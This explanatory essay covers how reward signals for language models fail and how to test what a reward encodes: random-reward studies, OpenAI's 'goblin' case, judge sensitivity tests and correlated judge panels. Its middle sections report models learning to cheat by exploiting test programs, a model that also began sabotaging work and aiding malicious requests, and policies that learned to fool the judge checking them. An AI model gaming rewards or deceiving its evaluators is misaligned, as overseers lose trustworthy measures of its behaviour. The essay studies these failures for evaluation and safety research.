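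Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. In their account, random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that account with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of main pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more specialised data. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained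 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. They conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has, as long as the prompt calls for it.

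The most striking scores in this work come from the best of 16 or 32 runs. With answers from the earlier version, the later one reached 80 per cent in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so it adds back some of the information that random rewards leave out. The average gains are better evidence, and they still show that the starting model matters.

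Whichever explanation is right, higher accuracy after training is weak evidence that the reward measured correctness, unless the same model improves less when trained with random rewards.

### The creature metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one misplaced preference spread through several of the company's models. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. Staff saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4 and traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

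OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, enthusiastic style. When it compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. This preference was criterion contamination, because the intended target was playfulness, not creatures. An occasional mention of a goblin may well be playful, so a person checking individual scores would have had little reason to object.

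The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common during training in responses to prompts with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without the instructions. The policy had learned a general habit from a reward that developers meant for one setting.

The habit then entered the training data for later models. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

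OpenAI's evidence for the spread is mostly the timing and pattern of the increases, and it did not report retraining a model without the reward for comparison. Its account is still more specific than its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it identified one reward that directly favoured the words, while in GPT-4o's case several changes coincided.

### From exploited rewards to wider misbehaviour

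Reused answers can pass on serious habits, such as cheating. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which cheated by exploiting the test program. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing. A small number of cheating examples can give reinforcement learning a behaviour to amplify, though they did not make cheating inevitable in this experiment.

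A policy that learns to cheat may also misbehave in situations where it was never rewarded for doing so. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious requests, and in some tests it tried to sabotage the work it was doing.

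When the researchers changed the training prompts to present the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The exploits earned a reward in both cases, so the reward alone does not explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules more generally, while a model rewarded for using a permitted shortcut mainly learns to use that shortcut.

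This may also be why some false rewards have limited effects. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the leaky-tests study look like honest attempts and do not involve cheating, though that study did not test whether the difference matters. Developers who find an error in a reward therefore need to know what kind of behaviour it rewarded and how often.

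## Testing what a reward encodes

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, counting how often it prefers the answer that raters preferred. This accuracy measures only how closely the model matches the criterion the raters applied. Suppose that in 70 per cent of medical comparisons, raters pick the answer that benefits the patient more. A perfect measure of benefit would then have an accuracy of 70 per cent, while a reward model that reproduced all the raters' choices, including their mistakes, would reach 100 per cent.

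Running more tests of this kind may not help, because they could all favour the same irrelevant feature. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares 17 reward models on five sets of test scores, including its own, and reports correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, so the tests rank the models in much the same way.

### Accuracy and the trained policy

A reward model can agree with most labels and still train a poor policy, because training seeks out the answers that the reward model overrates. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of training. They built ten reward models by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the reference reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, the researchers optimised one policy against the proxy and one against the reference, scored both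 with the reference, and calculated

share of gain kept = (score after training on proxy − starting score) / (score after training on reference − starting score)

If training on the reference adds 2 points and training on the proxy adds 1.5, the share is 0.75. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

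If a proxy's only fault were normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the policy's apparent gain is real. At 75 per cent accuracy, half of the gain would be real. The experiments did not always fit this account. With one model as the reference, heavy optimisation hardly reduced the reference score. With another, the score fell for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracy was similar. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes concern answers that the policy will learn to write.

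The best choice of test answers depends on how the reward model will be used. For reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy predicted results best when the tests compared good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n sampling, which changes the answers less, comparisons between middling and poor answers predicted results better. Ranking five answers to each prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly.

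No human judged the policies in these experiments, because the reference was another reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They had nine existing reward models label answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained policies and three unmodified models, without knowing which was which. On the site's scale, the best policy scored 1216 and the starting model 1178. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training had not made them more popular.

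The best predictor of these scores was a reward model's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their tests. It rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. But the researchers had chosen nine models that did well on RewardBench, which narrows the spread of scores, as prior selection did for the combat pilots. With so few models, the negative correlation could also be due to chance.

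A correlation of 0.77 is good evidence that a reward model that agrees with Chatbot Arena's voters will train a policy those voters like. It doesn't show that the policy benefits them, because the test labels and the final scores came from the same kind of vote. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, accuracy on the votes predicted them slightly less well. Accuracy at picking verifiably correct answers predicted the adjusted scores just as well as the original ones.

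A verifier's accuracy is also only a rough guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. In another study, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In a third, training with a judge that used a checklist produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on RewardBench.

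### Controlled edits

A more direct test is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a valid judge as one whose verdict changes when an edit alters the relevant quality and stays the same when it doesn't. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. In the heartburn case, turning paragraphs into a list tests invariance, and deleting the ibuprofen warning tests sensitivity.

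Developers need to measure both invariance and sensitivity, because a judge can score perfectly on one and zero on the other. It would be perfectly invariant if it gave every answer the same verdict, and perfectly sensitive if it changed its verdict after every edit. Testing whether length, formatting or the order of answers sways a judge measures only invariance.

Chen and colleagues tested seven model judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited the claims, and a model from a different family checked the edits. Three people who did not know which version was the original then decided whether the edited claim went further. Each judge graded the claims, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept the judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher.

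On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits (invariance), but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that strengthened a claim (sensitivity). Sensitivity ranged from 56 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
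| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a standing fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

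All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that widened a claim's scope (38.3 per cent on average) than to edits that made it sound more certain (26.2 per cent). A policy trained with such a judge might lose little reward by dropping its hedges.

The results cover only one quality, overclaiming in scientific text, and the judges were mostly small, inexpensive models. The test also counts a judge as missing a change if it grades the edited claim slightly lower but not past the cut-off. If developers used the grades themselves as rewards, that small difference could still push a policy in the right direction. The researchers had also planned to use padding and added detail as harmless edits, but had to leave them out because people in the human check disagreed over whether they changed the claim.

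Edits of this kind can also test a reward model or a rubric verifier. Fan and Yoon tested sensitivity by removing the required content from answers, and GPT-4o mini still credited 82 per cent of them.

### Labels that surface form can predict

An agreement test may miss an insensitive judge if the labels themselves follow surface form. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess the labels in five public datasets from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. One dataset contains ratings of single answers. The other four contain comparisons, where random guessing would be right half the time.

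| Dataset | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

RewardBench was designed to keep correct answers no longer than incorrect ones, so that preferring long answers would give no advantage. In the released data, however, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs, so the control mostly replaced an advantage for preferring long answers with one for preferring short answers. RM-Bench comes closest to chance because it presents each answer in three styles and compares every combination.

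The datasets can still be useful despite these figures. A reward model with 90 per cent accuracy on RewardBench must be using more than these surface features. Some surface features may also reflect real quality, especially in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. But a developer should compare a reward model's accuracy with the accuracy achievable from surface features alone, not just with 50 per cent.

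The gap can disappear. In one set of scientific claims, the labels recorded how each text had been generated, and that process also fixed its length and format, so the surface predictor was right on 99.6 per cent of pairs. A judge could score almost perfectly on such a set without comparing any claim with its evidence.

### The effect of one attribute

When a reward model gives continuous scores, developers can estimate how many points an attribute adds. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why the difference between the average scores of answers with and without the attribute can be a misleading estimate. If the unkind answers in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of typos, and kindness may appear to raise the score even if the reward model ignores it.

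Developers want to know the attribute's causal effect on reward, which is the average difference in reward between two versions of an answer that differ only in that attribute. A language model can write the second version, but it tends to change other things too. When Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it back, the scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had altered more than sentiment.

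Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a kind answer with typos scores 3.0. A language model rewrites it in a neutral tone but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to 3.3. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that kindness lowers the score by 0.3 points. The language model then makes the corrected answer kind again, and the score rises to 3.5. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them isolates the effect of kindness, a gain of 0.2 points.

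The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the change, and that they change the reward by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute. The first assumption fails if making an answer kinder always adds words and making it neutral always removes them, because the estimate then includes the effect of length. Reber and colleagues report that double rewriting estimated causal effects correctly in their tests, while other features strongly affected simple averages and single rewrites.

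An attribute's effect on reward can also differ by direction. Making helpful answers unhelpful may lower the reward more than making unhelpful answers helpful raises it, so an average over both directions can be a poor guide to how training will change a policy whose answers are already mostly helpful. A causal effect also doesn't show whether the attribute belongs in the reward, since that depends on the intended target.

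### Readable features

Double rewriting tests only attributes that somebody has thought of. To find others, researchers can extract features from the preference data and describe them in ordinary language. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) does this automatically, then fits a linear model that gives each feature a weight. The table shows some of the largest weights for two public datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Stanford Human Preferences.

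| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Includes educational content | 0.283 |
| Anthropic | Implies a misunderstanding | −0.215 |
| Anthropic | Has clear, distinct sections | 0.206 |
| Stanford | Conveys surprise | 0.217 |
| Stanford | Gives minimal detail and context | −0.172 |
| Stanford | Is longer and more detailed | 0.170 |

A developer who wanted to reward helpfulness would probably not have thought to test for surprise. But the weights are associations, so surprise may predict a high score only because it occurs alongside something else people liked.

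Other methods examine the reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, each active on relatively few inputs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model, collects the texts that activate each feature and has GPT-4o describe what they share. One feature that accompanied preferred answers responded to ethical matters such as privacy and respect, and another to calculation and programming.

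*SparseRM* (2025) applies a similar method to preferences for truthful answers. Four of the ten strongest features directly concerned whether a statement was correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another responded to concluding or summarising statements. A reward built on these features might therefore favour an answer for having a neat conclusion, as well as for being true. A language model wrote the descriptions, which may be wrong, so they are best treated as suggestions for what to edit next.

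### Trusted labels and user outcomes

Edits and features show what a reward responds to, but developers need evidence from outside the original labels to find out whether the reward tracks the intended target. One source is a sample of answers that experts have checked, or that researchers have built to have a known correct verdict.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how much the choice of answers can affect a reliability statistic. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each containing a known selection of ten facts, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which facts were present. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the known correct verdicts. The coefficient mainly reflected how the answers varied, and the same judge could have received a value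 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 on a differently constructed set.

Comparing the verdicts with the known facts was far more informative. The judge gave credit for 10.4 per cent of the missing facts but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present, so a policy could gain reward by hinting at facts without stating them. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer can see which items to rewrite. For most open-ended requests, researchers cannot build answers with known verdicts and depend on experts, who may disagree with one another.

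Users are another source of evidence, but they can also reward the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real logs of a user praising a model for answering a jailbreak. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions and finds that people often respond negatively to valid refusals. Without the step that corrects for this, the reward model became biased against refusing.

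Later outcomes are closer to the target than immediate reactions, as the shopping experiment with simulated hindsight showed. But they don't depend only on the chatbot's advice, since heartburn often fades whatever the chatbot says. To separate the effect of the advice from other causes, developers can randomly assign users to policies trained on different rewards. If heartburn fades by itself equally often in both groups, a difference in recovery is evidence about the policies. Such a trial is slow, exposes some users to worse advice, and still misses harms that nobody records.

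### Tracking a reference reward

A test before training cannot cover answers that the policy has not yet learned to write. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting a trusted reference reward alongside the training reward, for both the final policy and the best one reached during training. They also recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. If the training reward rises while the reference reward falls, developers can stop training and look for what the policy is exploiting.

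The reference reward can fail in the same way as the proxy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used to check them. In this way, one policy reached a win rate of 89.6 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer watching only the two scores would have seen both rise and concluded that training was going well.

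Even without training, a judge may be unreliable on unfamiliar text. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a finding by Schwinn and colleagues that models judging harmfulness can perform close to chance on answers from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A reference that agreed with experts on ordinary answers therefore needs checking again on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

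### Several imperfect checks

Each of these references needs validating, which would require another reference, and so on. Developers can avoid this regress by using several imperfect references whose errors are independent. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of judges grows. Three independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a correct majority 78 per cent of the time, and nine do so 90 per cent of the time. Developers still need some reason to think that each judge is better than chance at detecting the intended target, but they don't have to validate any judge against a perfect one.

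Model judges do not meet the condition of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure independence, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges provide nine votes, and if it is 1 they provide one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

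The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8 per cent). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong about one time in eleven. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

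Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But differences in difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap in the main dataset. The panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* reports a similar pattern for judgements of whether an article supports a summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human raters. But no model judge matched the human labels more than about 74 per cent of the time, and a smaller model trained for the task correlated better with those labels than any of them did. Model judges that agree may therefore be making the same mistake.

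Checks of different kinds are more likely to fail for different reasons. In the heartburn case, a rater may not know about ibuprofen, a doctor may know but overlook the patient's mention of it, and a trial that compares recoveries may be too small to detect a difference. If two checks each miss a faulty reward 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it 9 per cent of the time, but if they miss it for the same reason, using both is no better than using one.

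Model judges can still reduce the number of trusted labels developers need, because developers can use a small trusted sample to estimate and correct a judge's bias. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce that number by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.
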